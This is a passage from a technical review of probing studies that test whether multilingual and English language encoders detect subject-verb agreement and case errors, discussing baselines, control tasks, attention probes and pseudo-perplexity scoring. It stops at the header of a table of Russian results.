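Scores are highest for the person of the Russian predicate, but they are also the least impressive, because a baseline that uses only counts of character strings reaches 0.81, equal to mBERT and above both distilled models. This is probably because first- and second-person verbs are rare in the source texts, so an ending like *-esh'* is a sign of corruption whatever the subject is. Scores are lower for the number of the Russian subject, but XLM-R beats the best baseline by 0.21 there, the largest lead in the table.

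For Russian subject case, XLM-R leads by 0.15, but some of this lead may have little to do with noticing an error. Most Russian subjects are nominative, so the corruption usually removes a nominative word from the sentence, and a classifier could do fairly well by estimating how many nominative words there are. Character strings allow only a rough estimate, because some nouns, such as *zavod*, look the same in the nominative and the accusative. An encoder can use the context to tell the two cases apart, so its averaged vector could reveal a shortage of nominatives even if nothing in the network had marked the sentence as wrong.

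A high score on detecting deleted articles doesn't by itself show that an encoder captures grammar, because a classifier can detect a missing "the" without using grammar. The encoders score between 0.95 and 0.98 on this task in English, French and German, and so do counts of character strings. Sentence length alone reaches only 0.52 to 0.56.

### Small tests and scores below chance

For a classifier that guesses, the standard error of the ROC-AUC depends only on the number of test sentences. With *n* sentences, half of them corrupted, it is

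√((*n* + 1) / (3*n*²)).

With 60 test sentences for English subject number, the standard error is 0.075, so guessing would score between about 0.35 and 0.65 in 95% of such tests. The scores of 0.51 to 0.53 are therefore compatible with either no sensitivity or moderate sensitivity. XLM-R's 0.59 for the English predicate is less than two standard errors above chance. For Russian subject case, the standard error is only 0.012, and chance can't explain the encoders' scores.

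A model's lead over a baseline is less certain than its lead over 0.5, because the baseline score is also noisy. XLM-R beats the baseline by 0.05 on predicate person, which is only about twice the standard error of the difference, assuming the two scores are independent.

These calculations use the sizes of the test splits because some totals in the paper are wrong. For example, the total given for German subject number is 6,005, the same as for German demonstratives, but its three splits add up to 7,725. The actual tests may have been smaller than the splits, since the code that Mikhailov and colleagues released uses 1,500 training and 1,000 test sentences by default. If they kept these settings, the standard error for Russian subject case would be about 0.018, which is still small.

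More strangely, some of the baselines score well below chance. For English subject number they range from 0.35 to 0.43, which could be random variation with 60 sentences. But for German predicate number, the two baselines that count word pieces score 0.38 and 0.39. With 4,375 test sentences, 0.38 is almost 14 standard errors below 0.5, and with 1,000 it would still be more than 6.

One possible explanation is that a sentence and its corrupted version ended up in different splits. Mikhailov and colleagues state that no sentence occurs in two splits, but a check for identical sentences would not catch these pairs because the two strings differ. Suppose that "It makes a huge difference" is in the training set, labelled correct, and "It make a huge difference" is in the test set. A classifier that counts word pieces has learned to associate "huge" and "difference" with correct sentences, so it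 gives the corrupted version a low error score. If this happens often, the ROC-AUC falls below 0.5. A classifier that counts character strings would suffer less because it also picks up endings shared by many verbs, and it does score 0.60 on the same German task. This explanation is an inference and would need to be checked against the released data.

If it is right, the encoders' scores are probably too low as well, since an averaged vector also reflects what a sentence is about. This is another reason not to take the English results as evidence that the encoders haven't learned agreement. Comparing probabilities gives a very different result for the same encoder. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) reports that XLM-R scored 96.9% on the English agreement pairs of MultiBLiMP, and that the newer encoder mmBERT scored 97.3%.

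### Layers, neurons and further training

Mikhailov and colleagues also probed each layer separately. Their probes detected deleted words best from layers 3 to 8 and wrong inflections best from layers 5 to 12. This order is plausible because a missing article disturbs neighbouring words, while an agreement error becomes detectable only when the encoder relates the verb to its subject. *Derivational Probing* reports consistent evidence. In its examples of correct agreement, the smaller BERT first built the structure inside the subject phrase and then aligned the subject with the verb at around layer 5. In its examples of failure, the model linked the two before the subject phrase was complete.

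Mikhailov and colleagues also ranked individual neurons, where a neuron is one position in a layer's vector, such as the 300th number in layer 7. They joined the vectors of all layers, trained a linear classifier on the result with a penalty that pushes many weights towards zero, and counted how many of the top 20% of neurons lay in each layer. For Russian subject case, the top neurons were mainly in layers 6 to 11 of mBERT and 5 to 12 of XLM-R. For predicate gender, they were mainly in layers 6 to 11 of XLM-R but spread over all layers of the other encoders.

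The top neurons for English subject number were also spread over all layers, which Mikhailov and colleagues connect with English having little inflection. Poor probe performance seems at least as good an explanation. The English probes scored close to chance after training on 471 sentences, and if a classifier has learned no reliable signal, its top neurons will be largely random and therefore also spread over all layers.

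A third method, which needs no error labels, uses a correlation-based measure called ckasim to compare an encoder's vectors for the original and corrupted sentences. Within a single encoder, the two sets typically became more similar in layers 7 to 12. Mikhailov and colleagues suggest that the upper layers may restore the meaning of a damaged sentence. The probes still detect wrong inflections in much the same layers. Both results can be true because two vectors can be nearly identical overall but differ consistently in one direction, which is enough for a linear classifier.

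Nastase and Merlo (2025) found a related mismatch in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, which compared averaged vectors with the vector of the special marker at the start of the sentence. In the encoders ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3, the two vectors were almost at right angles, yet probes trained on either one did about equally well on many linguistic tasks. Overall similarity is thus a poor guide to what a probe can extract. The ckasim comparison and the probes for errors also examined different vectors, the first using the marker's vector and the second the average.

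Mikhailov and colleagues then repeated their tests after fine-tuning the encoders, or training them further, on part-of-speech tagging (labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on). Most scores for agreement and case moved by 0.03 or less. XLM-R's score rose from 0.82 to 0.84 on Russian subject case, while MiniLM's fell from 0.71 to 0.64 on the French predicate. Many of these changes are too small to distinguish from noise.

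Fine-tuning lowered scores more when a word was masked and the probe had to predict from the vector at that position whether the word had a certain feature. For Russian gender, mBERT's score dropped from 0.67 to 0.50. Part-of-speech tagging never requires an encoder to guess a hidden word, so an encoder fine-tuned on it may well lose some of that ability while still responding to visible errors.

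### Does the probe read the answer or learn it?

The main objection to probes is that they may learn the task themselves, and a larger test set doesn't remove that objection. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, an online introduction to the problem, uses a camera as an analogy. One can train a network to recognise objects in a camera's pictures, but that doesn't show that the camera has learned to recognise them.

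Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging with 45 labels. For the control task, a program draws a random label for each word in the vocabulary and gives it to every occurrence of that word. "Make" might always count as a preposition, for instance. No encoder can have learned these arbitrary labels beforehand, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang then define

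selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task.

They tested this on ELMo, a recurrent predecessor of BERT. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units changed these to 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe was only 0.1 points better on real tags but far better at memorising random ones. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points, with 97.2% accuracy on real tags.

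Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probes may have done better on the first layer because they can identify the word itself more easily there.

By this standard, the linear probe in *Morph Call* was a good choice, though it can still memorise when data are scarce. Each mBERT vector has 768 numbers, so a linear classifier can normally fit any labels for 471 training sentences perfectly, even random ones. Mikhailov and colleagues mention the criticism of probes, but they rely on surface baselines and report no control tasks.

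Hewitt and Liang's control would not have worked on whole-sentence vectors without changes, because a useful control has to attach its random labels to something that recurs. Words recur, so a probe that has memorised the random label of "make" can use it in the test, but most sentences occur only once. If every sentence gets its own random label, nothing in the training set helps with the test set, so the control score is about 0.5 and selectivity is just the original score minus 0.5.

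*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes of step-by-step reasoning, whose success depends partly on the position in the chain. One of its controls therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label. A similar control for agreement errors could give all sentences with the same verb the same random label, which would show how much a probe can gain from recognising verbs.

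### Replies to control tasks

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the problem but objects to the control task as a solution because it is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best strategy is therefore to memorise each word's label and guess the most frequent label for unknown words. How well a probe does this may reveal little about how it handles a task that depends on context, such as agreement.

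*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with description length, the number of bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. The message is short if a simple rule connects the vectors to the labels, but long if the labels are random, even if a powerful probe can eventually memorise them. With this measure, researchers don't have to search for a probe size that gives high selectivity.

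A later objection is that success on random labels may not come from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through prompts to the language model. It reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. Judged by selectivity, it would be the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. If success on random labels depended only on the probe, it should learn them equally well from any vectors. Hewitt and Liang's figures suggest that it doesn't, since the same linear probe reached 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and, by subtraction, 65.2% on its second.

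So selectivity depends on the vectors as well as the probe, and a low value does not prove that the encoder lacks the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, still presents the method as a baseline for probes. Another check is to run the same probe on an encoder with random weights. The *Morph Call* code has an option for this, but the published baselines don't include it.

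### Probes on newer models

A probe can't learn to detect agreement errors from training examples that contain none. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to six decoders in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. They corrupted 50,000 English sentences by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. Then they trained a linear probe on the vector of the last token and tested it on BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 English minimal pairs.

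On subject-verb agreement, the probe's ROC-AUC was between 0.76 and 0.86, depending on the model, and it ranked the two sentences correctly in 88% to 97% of pairs. The models' own sentence probabilities gave a ROC-AUC of only 0.60 to 0.64 and ranked 79% to 88% of pairs correctly. Because the probe was trained on other kinds of corruption, its success is much harder to attribute to learning the task. The result also suggests that the English scores in *Morph Call* are due more to small, possibly flawed data than to the language, although Wang and colleagues' models are also much larger than mBERT.

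The same English-trained probe did worse on a Russian collection of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, with a ROC-AUC of 0.58 to 0.65. That collection mixes many kinds of error, so the score doesn't measure agreement or case errors separately.

Wang and colleagues also found that a probe worked well on BLiMP with only about ten selected neurons. Randomly picked neurons did worse but still carried some of the signal. Since the information is so widely available, a list of top neurons like the one from *Morph Call* shows where a classifier can find it, but there may be many other places.

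Li and Kim (2026) use a very simple probe in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*. They subtract the average vector of the ungrammatical sentences from that of the grammatical ones. A new sentence counts as grammatical if its vector, after centring, points in the direction of this difference. They require the probe to beat a control, built the same way from shuffled labels, by at least five percentage points.

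They fitted this probe to example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook and tested it on BLiMP's 67 sets. It succeeded on 13.4% of the sets with the smallest of 25 decoders (14 million parameters) and on 94.0% with the largest (14 billion).

Li and Kim also use a control that suits decoders particularly well, training probes on the token just before the error. The two versions of a sentence do not yet differ in grammaticality at that point, and these probes do no better than noise. This control would fail with an encoder, because an encoder's vector for a word also contains information about the words that follow.

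Encoders appear less often in the recent work. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, including both sizes of BERT and the newer DeBERTa-v3. For English, their probes predicted the inflection of single words, such as singular or plural, with at least 0.9 accuracy in most layers. Following Hewitt and Liang, their control task gave each word form a random label, and selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6. These results show that the vectors contain the information needed to check agreement, but not that a model performs the check, since "girls" is plural in both "The girls have" and "The girls has".

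Nastase and Merlo come closer to the design of *Morph Call*, with linear probes on averaged sentence vectors. They tested four encoders, including mBERT and XLM-R, on a large set of tasks that contains BLiMP sets for subject-verb agreement. With all four encoders, the average gave the best score on tasks in morphology, syntax and semantics more often than the marker's vector or the vector of one random token, which supports the use of the average in *Morph Call*. One of the encoders, ELECTRA, was trained to decide for each token whether another network had produced it, rather than to fill gaps, so its training task was already close to spotting a wrong word.

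## Classifiers that must find or name the wrong word

A classifier can flag a sentence as wrong without information about where the error is. For example, the probes in *Morph Call* could have flagged Russian case errors by detecting a shortage of nominative words. It is harder to locate the error through such a shortcut. To mark "smile" in "The farmer near the parents smile" but not in "The farmers near the parents smile", a classifier needs a signal that is specific to the verb and depends on the subject.

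If every error in the data is on a present-tense verb, a classifier that must locate the error can also take a shortcut by simply pointing to a present-tense verb. It will often be right because many sentences have only one. So a score for locating errors means little without a baseline that shows how often this guess is right.

### A probe that chooses which words to read

In *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors*, Yin, Long and colleagues (2020) tried to imitate the errors that people make. They drew on NUCLE, a corpus of about 59,800 sentences from student essays with corrections, and introduced eight common types of error into clean text. For articles and prepositions, their program makes a swap more often when learners do. For agreement, it swaps the third person singular and the other present-tense form, as Linzen and colleagues did.

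For each type of error, Yin and colleagues took 10,000 English sentences of 10 to 60 tokens and corrupted half of them, usually with one or two errors per sentence. They used 8,000 sentences for training and 1,000 for testing. The encoders were ELMo, the smaller BERT, and RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained on ten times as much text. They froze all three encoders and trained a separate probe on each layer.

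Their probe doesn't average the word vectors. It computes a weight *α* for each vector *h* and adds up the weighted vectors to get a sentence vector *s*:

*s* = Σ *α*ⱼ*h*ⱼ, with *α*ⱼ = softmax(*v*ᵀ tanh(*Wh*ⱼ)).

The probe learns the matrix *W* and the vector *v* in training, and the softmax ensures that the weights are positive and sum to 1. If the weights for "The farmer near the parents smile" were 0.02, 0.15, 0.03, 0.02, 0.08 and 0.70, the sentence vector *s* would consist mostly of the vector for "smile". A linear classifier then predicts from *s* whether the sentence has an error. In training, the probe gets only this yes-or-no answer, not the position of the error. Yin and colleagues count an error as located if the wrong word has one of the two largest weights.

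The probes classified 87.8% of sentences correctly with BERT, 90.4% with RoBERTa and 84.3% with ELMo, averaged over the eight error types and using the best layer for each. The same probes classified about 65% correctly when given the input vectors, before any layer had added context. The error was among the two top-ranked words 79.3% of the time with BERT and 80.3% with RoBERTa, compared with 48.6% and 53.4% for their input vectors.

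For agreement errors alone, the picture varies a good deal between layers:

| Encoder and layer | Sentences classified correctly | Errors located |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, input vectors | 70.3% | 63.6% |
| BERT, layer 5 | 91.7% | 62.2% |
| BERT, layer 7 | 95.3% | 61.3% |
| BERT, layer 10 | 94.9% | 92.4% |
| BERT, layer 12 | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| RoBERTa, input vectors | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| RoBERTa, layer 1 | 88.4% | 93.5% |
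| RoBERTa, layer 2 | 90.9% | 60.5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 3 | 94.3% | 96.2% |
| RoBERTa, layer 9 | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 93.1% | 30.6% |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 89.9% | 49.2% |

BERT's input vectors contain no information about a verb's subject, yet the probe locates 63.6% of errors with them, probably because it has learned to give present-tense verbs a large weight. Layer 7 is BERT's best layer for classifying sentences, but the probe locates 61.3% of errors with it, no better than with the input vectors. Only layers 10 to 12 give results far above 63.6%.

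The scores for BERT and RoBERTa are mostly either around 60% or above 90%. RoBERTa goes from 93.5% to 60.5% and back to 96.2% in its first three layers, and it's hard to believe that information about the verb disappears in layer 2 and returns in layer 3. A likelier explanation is that in some layers the probe relied on the subject or another neighbouring word instead of the verb. An agreement error is a mismatch between two words, so the vectors of both may contain a trace of it, and the probe needs only one of them to classify the sentence. If so, a low score for locating errors does not show that the verb's vector lacks the signal. Yin and colleagues also give a single figure per layer, so some of the jumps may come from chance differences between training runs.

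They also tried locating errors without a trained probe. Each of BERT's 12 layers has 12 attention heads, components that set how much each word's new vector takes from every other word. Some heads located 50% to 60% of errors. Head 2 in layer 9 and head 6 in layer 10 were good at finding agreement errors and other wrong verb forms. But a head that mostly attends to verbs could do about as well, as the probe on the input vectors did.

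### Which neighbours an error disturbs

In a further experiment, Yin and colleagues collected sentences with real learner errors from NUCLE, each differing from its correction in a single token. Of these, 2,513 had agreement errors. They masked each word within six tokens of the error, one at a time, and compared the probability that BERT gave the hidden word in the correct and the incorrect sentence.

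In one of their examples, a number error in the determiner changes "this group of people" to "these group of people". The error mainly affects the noun that the determiner should match. The probability of "group" falls by 0.41, while the probabilities of the other words within two tokens fall by less than 0.1.

For agreement errors, the largest drops were in the words before the verb, where an English subject usually is. This is consistent with BERT using a verb's number to predict its subject. But the results are averaged by distance from the error, and the subject is often right next to the verb. A model that had only learned which words commonly occur side by side would also give "girls" a lower probability before "sings". Ruling that out would require a separate analysis of sentences with an attractor between the subject and the verb.

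### One label per word

Davis, Bryant and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for targeted syntactic knowledge through grammatical error detection*, trained linear probes to label each word as right or wrong from its own vector. Unlike the attention probe, these probes learned from examples with the errors marked. They had to label correct verbs as right, so finding the verbs was not enough.

One set of training sentences came from essays by learners of English. Davis and colleagues corrected every error except agreement errors and kept the 1,936 sentences that still had one. For comparison, they drew five sets of the same size from Wikipedia's edit history. They tested the probes on about 252,500 template sentences, based on a set that Rebecca Marvin and Tal Linzen published in 2018. All the test sentences draw on the same 13 verbs, and half have an agreement error.

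The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of marked words that are really wrong) with recall (the share of wrong words that the probe marks):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A baseline that marks every verb as wrong has a recall of 1. In sentences with one verb, half the verbs are wrong, so precision is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. In sentences with two verbs, precision is 0.25 and F1 is 0.40. Over the whole test, the baseline's F1 is 0.43.

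| Model | Type | Trained on learner essays | Trained on Wikipedia edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | encoder | 0.95 (layer 9) | 0.89 (layer 10) |
| BERT | encoder | 0.89 (layer 12) | 0.73 (layer 12) |
| RoBERTa | encoder | 0.80 (layer 5) | 0.70 (layer 5) |
| XLNet, context from both sides | mixed | 0.59 (layer 6) | 0.51 (layer 6) |
| XLNet, context from the left | mixed | 0.48 (layer 3) | 0.43 (layer 3) |
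| GPT-2 | decoder | 0.45 (layer 6) | 0.48 (layer 6) |

Each score comes from the layer that did best on the test sentences, which slightly inflates every model's result. XLNet falls between the two families because its developers trained it to predict words one at a time but in varying orders, which lets it use context from both sides.

ELECTRA's lead is unsurprising because it was trained to spot replaced words. Davis and colleagues note that 1.5% of the tokens in BERT's and RoBERTa's training text were also replacements, and they can't rule out that this contributed to the gap between the encoders and the other models. Missing context doesn't explain GPT-2's poor result, because the subject comes before the verb in these sentences. The result also doesn't hold for decoders in general, since Wang and colleagues later got good results on English agreement from larger ones.

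In BERT, the probes stay close to the baseline up to layer 5, then rise from 0.61 at layer 7 to 0.89 at layer 12. Yin and colleagues' attention probe already classified 91.7% of sentences correctly at layer 5. The two results are compatible because the attention probe can combine the vectors of several words, while a probe with one label per word can detect the mismatch only if it shows in the verb's own vector. The attention probe, too, located BERT's agreement errors reliably only from layer 10.

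Davis and colleagues ran two checks on what their probes had learned. They tested the BERT and ELECTRA probes on other kinds of learner error and got an average F1 of only 0.04, so the probes don't just mark anything odd. They also removed every sentence containing a test verb other than "to be" from the Wikipedia data used to train the BERT probe. With the smallest training set, this lowered the score by about 0.05 in layers 8 to 10, and with four or eight times as much data it made no difference. The probe had therefore not just memorised which forms of particular verbs tend to be wrong.

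Error detection carried over less well from one kind of text to another. BERT's score on template sentences was 0.16 lower when the probe was trained on Wikipedia sentences than when it was trained on learner essays, and more Wikipedia data didn't help. Davis and colleagues suggest that the essays may resemble the template sentences more closely, but they also conclude that the models don't encode agreement errors robustly. Both probes were tested on the same vectors, and the linear probe trained on essays found most of the errors. The signal itself seems to vary with the kind of text, so a rule that separates right from wrong verbs in Wikipedia text works only partly on short template sentences.

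Results also depended on sentence structure. Most probes for BERT and RoBERTa scored at least 0.90 on simple sentences such as "The author laughs". RoBERTa's scores fell, especially with probes trained on Wikipedia, when a prepositional phrase or relative clause separated the subject from the verb, as in "The officers that love the skater smile". They also fell for verbs inside a relative clause. BERT's last layer did well on most structures when the probe was trained on essays.

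The probes never marked a noun as wrong, although changing either the noun or the verb would correct "The authors laughs". This is probably because the training labels always put the error on the verb. Locating an agreement error therefore partly means following the annotators' convention.

### Errors inside translation encoders

Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, later applied the same kind of probe to the encoders of four translation systems (OPUS-MT, M2M100, mBART and NLLB). In each system, the encoder processes the source sentence and a decoder generates the translation. They put one wrong article, preposition or noun number into each sentence of European Parliament speeches. None of these errors directly tests subject-verb agreement or case, though a noun with the wrong number may also disagree with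 its verb.

For noun number, the highest F1 was 0.48 on English sentences and 0.84 on French ones. Issam and colleagues point out that French articles and adjectives also show number, so the words around a noun reveal the error. In English, changing "the report" to "the reports" often leaves a correct sentence, with no error for a probe to find. Differences in the languages and the data may therefore explain much of the gap, which is weak evidence of a difference in what the encoders have learned.

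Issam and colleagues propose that the encoder first detects an error and then corrects it. In most cases the probes improved through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Meanwhile, the vectors of the wrong words generally became more similar to those of the right words, as measured by CKA, a similarity score for two sets of vectors. Mikhailov and colleagues had suggested something similar for the upper layers of their encoders. Greater similarity alone is weak evidence of correction, because the right and wrong words share a context and every layer mixes more of it into their vectors.

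The stronger evidence comes from fine-tuning the encoders on sentences with errors, which made the wrong word's vectors almost identical to the right word's. The probes then did worse in the deeper layers, as one would expect if little of the error remained. Translations also improved. Article errors in English sentences had lowered the scores of NLLB's Spanish translations by 0.74 points on COMET, an automatic measure of quality. The loss was 0.01 after fine-tuning on such errors and 0.68 after fine-tuning on clean text. Issam and colleagues found similar patterns with a mixture of wrong noun, verb and adjective forms, which a program had selected to damage the translation.

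A translation encoder trained on faulty sentences benefits from removing an error, because the decoder then has a clean sentence to translate. This explanation doesn't obviously extend to BERT, whose last layer gave Davis and colleagues their best results.

### Puzzles in which each mistake has a name

Instead of asking for the position of an error, Merlo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Blackbird Language Matrices*, offer several wrong answers and look at which one a model picks. Each puzzle shows seven correct sentences in a regular pattern, and the task is to choose the eighth from a list. In the agreement puzzles, the subject alternates between singular and plural while the number of nouns between subject and verb grows. For a puzzle about broken computers, the candidates include these:

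| Candidate | Type |
|---|---|
| The computers with the programs of the experiment are broken | correct |
| The computers with the programs of the experiments is broken | agreement error on the verb |
| The computers with the program of the experiments is broken | agreement error on the first noun after the subject |
| The computers with the programs of the experiment is broken | agreement error on the second noun after the subject |
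| The computers with the program of the experiment are broken | grammatical, but breaks the pattern |

All three agreement errors combine a plural subject with a singular verb. In an error "on the verb", the verb matches no noun in the sentence, while in an error "on a noun" it matches an attractor. A model that chose errors on nouns more often would seem to be matching the verb with a nearby noun.

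Merlo and colleagues tested one encoder, ELECTRA, and one decoder, OpenAI's original GPT. They averaged the word vectors of each sentence and trained a small network on 2,000 puzzles to predict the vector of the answer. In English, French, Italian and Romanian, most of the wrong answers chosen were grammatical sentences that broke the pattern. GPT did worse overall and also chose some sentences with agreement errors in many of the tests. A second system, which first compressed each sentence vector to five numbers, chose far fewer of these.

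Merlo and colleagues take this to mean that the models have learned the grammar but not the logic of the puzzle. The published template allows a simpler explanation, because every candidate with an agreement error has a singular verb and every other candidate has a plural one. A network could avoid all these errors by learning that the eighth sentence has a plural verb, without comparing the verb with its subject. The choice between errors on the verb and on a noun would still be informative, but such errors were rare.

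Another of their experiments shows more directly what an averaged vector contains. From ELECTRA's averages, a network had to choose which of eight sentences had the same pattern of singular and plural phrases as a given sentence. It scored an F1 of 0.96 in English and 0.90 in Romanian, so the averages still contained the number of the subject and verb phrases. All these sentences were correct, however, so the network did not have to detect an error.

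### Why two studies of English disagree

Yin and colleagues classified about 95% of English sentences correctly for agreement errors, but the English scores in *Morph Call* were near chance, with a ROC-AUC between 0.51 and 0.59. The use of accuracy in one study and ROC-AUC in the other can't explain the gap. An accuracy of 95% implies a ROC-AUC of at least 0.90 when a test has equal numbers of right and wrong sentences, because every wrong sentence the probe flags ranks above every correct one it passes.

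Yin and colleagues highlight the best layers, while Mikhailov and colleagues average over all of them, but this difference also matters little. In Yin and colleagues' study, the mean accuracy for agreement errors over BERT's 12 layers is 91.0%, only about four points below the best layer. For RoBERTa, the mean is 94.1%.

Training size probably matters more. Yin and colleagues had 8,000 training sentences, and *Morph Call* had 1,115 for the English predicate and 471 for the subject. Yet Davis and colleagues needed only 1,936, although their sentences had a label on every word, which makes each one more informative. The German results also suggest that size isn't the whole explanation. *Morph Call* has 26,415 German training sentences for the number of the predicate, but the encoders scored only 0.67 to 0.77. This evidence is weaker if the researchers kept their code's default limit of 1,500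 training sentences.

The way the probes combine word vectors is probably a large part of the answer. A plain average dilutes the signal in the verb's vector so much that a classifier trained on a few hundred examples may never find it. The attention probe can give the verb most of the weight. It is also more flexible, so it can learn more of the task on its own, but it reached only 70.3% with the input vectors, which limits how much of the 95% it could have reached without context.

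The data differ too. Yin and colleagues corrupted half of their sentences and left the other half unchanged, so no sentence should appear in both versions. *Morph Call* has both versions of its sentences, and its scores may be lower because pairs were split between training and test. Some of Yin and colleagues' sentences contain two errors, which makes them easier to flag, and their encoders learned from English alone rather than from about a hundred languages. Running the attention probe on the *Morph Call* sentences, with each pair kept together in either the training or the test set, would show how much of the gap is due to the probe.

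## Comparing probabilities: agreement errors

In tests that compare probabilities, a model passes an item if it gives the correct word or sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one. These tests don't need a classifier, so a high score can't come from a probe that learned the task on its own.

### Scoring a word or a sentence

The simplest version of the test hides only the verb. Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 0.4 and "is" a probability of 0.04 in "The keys ___ here". The model passes because it gives the correct verb the higher probability. The remaining 0.56 goes to other words, such as "were".

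A sentence score hides every word piece in turn, leaves the rest of the sentence visible, and records the probability of the piece that belongs there. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. Many researchers convert the sum into pseudo-perplexity, which for a sentence of *n* pieces is

exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log P(piece *i* | all other pieces)).

A lower value means a more probable sentence. Here are made-up numbers for two sentences:

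| Sentence | "The" | "keys" | Verb | "here" | Product | Pseudo-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys are here | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0004 | 7.1 |
| The keys is here | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.000002 | 26.6 |

The first product is 200 times the second, although "are" is only ten times as probable as "is". The remaining factor of 20 comes from "keys", which is less probable next to "is" than next to "are". An agreement error therefore lowers the sentence score at both mismatched words.

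The product is called "pseudo" because it is not a true sentence probability. A decoder multiplies the probability of each word given the words before it, and these products add up to 1 over all possible sentences. A masked model predicts each word from the words on both sides, so its products need not add up to 1. The method is also slow, because the encoder processes the sentence once for each piece. Running all of RuBLiMP on one graphics processor took Taktasheva and colleagues about 11 hours with an encoder and 1.5 hours with a decoder. Sentence scores are still common because they also work when the error is in the subject or when the two verb forms have different numbers of pieces.

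### Words in several pieces

BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". The original method hides only one piece at a time, so each is easy to predict from the other two. Kauf and Ivanova (2023) showed in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* that this gives rare words much too high a score.

Scoring each piece of a split word while the other pieces are visible can reverse the result of an agreement test. Suppose that a sentence begins "The farmers" and that the model treats "admire" as a single piece but splits "admires" into "admire" and "s". The correct form "admire" has a probability of 0.01. In the incorrect sentence, each of the two pieces has a probability of 0.2 when the other is visible. Their product is 0.04, so the incorrect form scores higher.

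Kauf and Ivanova hide the target piece together with all later pieces of the same word. The score becomes

Σ log P(piece *t* of word *w* | all other words, and the pieces of *w* before *t*).

The model now has to predict "admire" without seeing the "s". If that probability is 0.005 and the "s" then gets 0.2, the product is 0.001 and the correct form wins. Kauf and Ivanova also tried hiding the whole word each time, and hiding everything to the right of the target, as in a decoder. The results for subject-verb agreement in BLiMP, in percent of pairs, differ a good deal:

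| Hidden along with the target piece | BERT, smaller | BERT, larger | RoBERTa, smaller | RoBERTa, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.4 | 91.9 | 91.9 | 91.4 |
| Later pieces of the same word | 92.1 | 91.2 | 94.0 | 93.2 |
| All other pieces of the same word | 88.5 | 86.7 | 91.1 | 89.7 |
| All later pieces of the sentence | 50.7 | 63.0 | 81.6 | 86.0 |

People chose the correct sentence in 90.9% of cases. The correction adds about two points for RoBERTa and subtracts less than one for BERT. RoBERTa probably benefits more because it splits more words. In Kauf and Ivanova's main dataset, it splits 40.3% of them, while BERT splits 19.6%. The correction has since become more widely used. For example, *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer, 2025) applies it to its masked models.

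### Goldberg's test of BERT

Goldberg avoided split words altogether by hiding only the verb and dropping every item in which either form was not a single piece. This removed about 15% of the template pairs, so the results apply to fairly common verbs. Besides the Wikipedia sentences on which BERT scored about 97%, the test used Marvin and Linzen's templates:

| Position of the verb | BERT, smaller | BERT, larger | LSTM | People |
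|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| After a prepositional phrase | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| After a relative clause about the subject's own action | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| After an object relative clause with "that" | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| After an object relative clause without "that" | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Inside an object relative clause without "that" | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
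| Inside a clause such as "the author laughs" in "The mechanics said the author laughs" | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

BERT scores close to the human level on most structures and far above the LSTM wherever other words separate the subject from the verb. As with the Wikipedia sentences, the comparison is not strict. The larger BERT model is no better overall.

The last row is odd because BERT gets 17% of the pairs wrong even though the subject stands right before its verb. Goldberg suspected that the LSTM's 0.99 came from overfitting to this construction, but that would not explain BERT's errors. Another test replaced the content words of natural sentences with random ones of the same grammatical type. The smaller BERT chose the right verb form in 83% of these 383 pairs, compared with about 74% for an earlier LSTM. Goldberg took the results on templates and nonsense sentences as a sign of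 real syntactic generalisation, though they are well below the 97% on Wikipedia.

### Eleven kinds of agreement error in Russian

Taktasheva and colleagues compared pseudo-perplexities for nine encoders. Three of them, the two sizes of ruBERT and ruRoBERTa, learned from Russian text only. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each encoder chose the correct sentence:

| Subject and error | ruBERT base | ruBERT large | ruRoBERTa | DistilBERT | mBERT | XLM-R base | XLM-R large | RemBERT | mDeBERTa | People |
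|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
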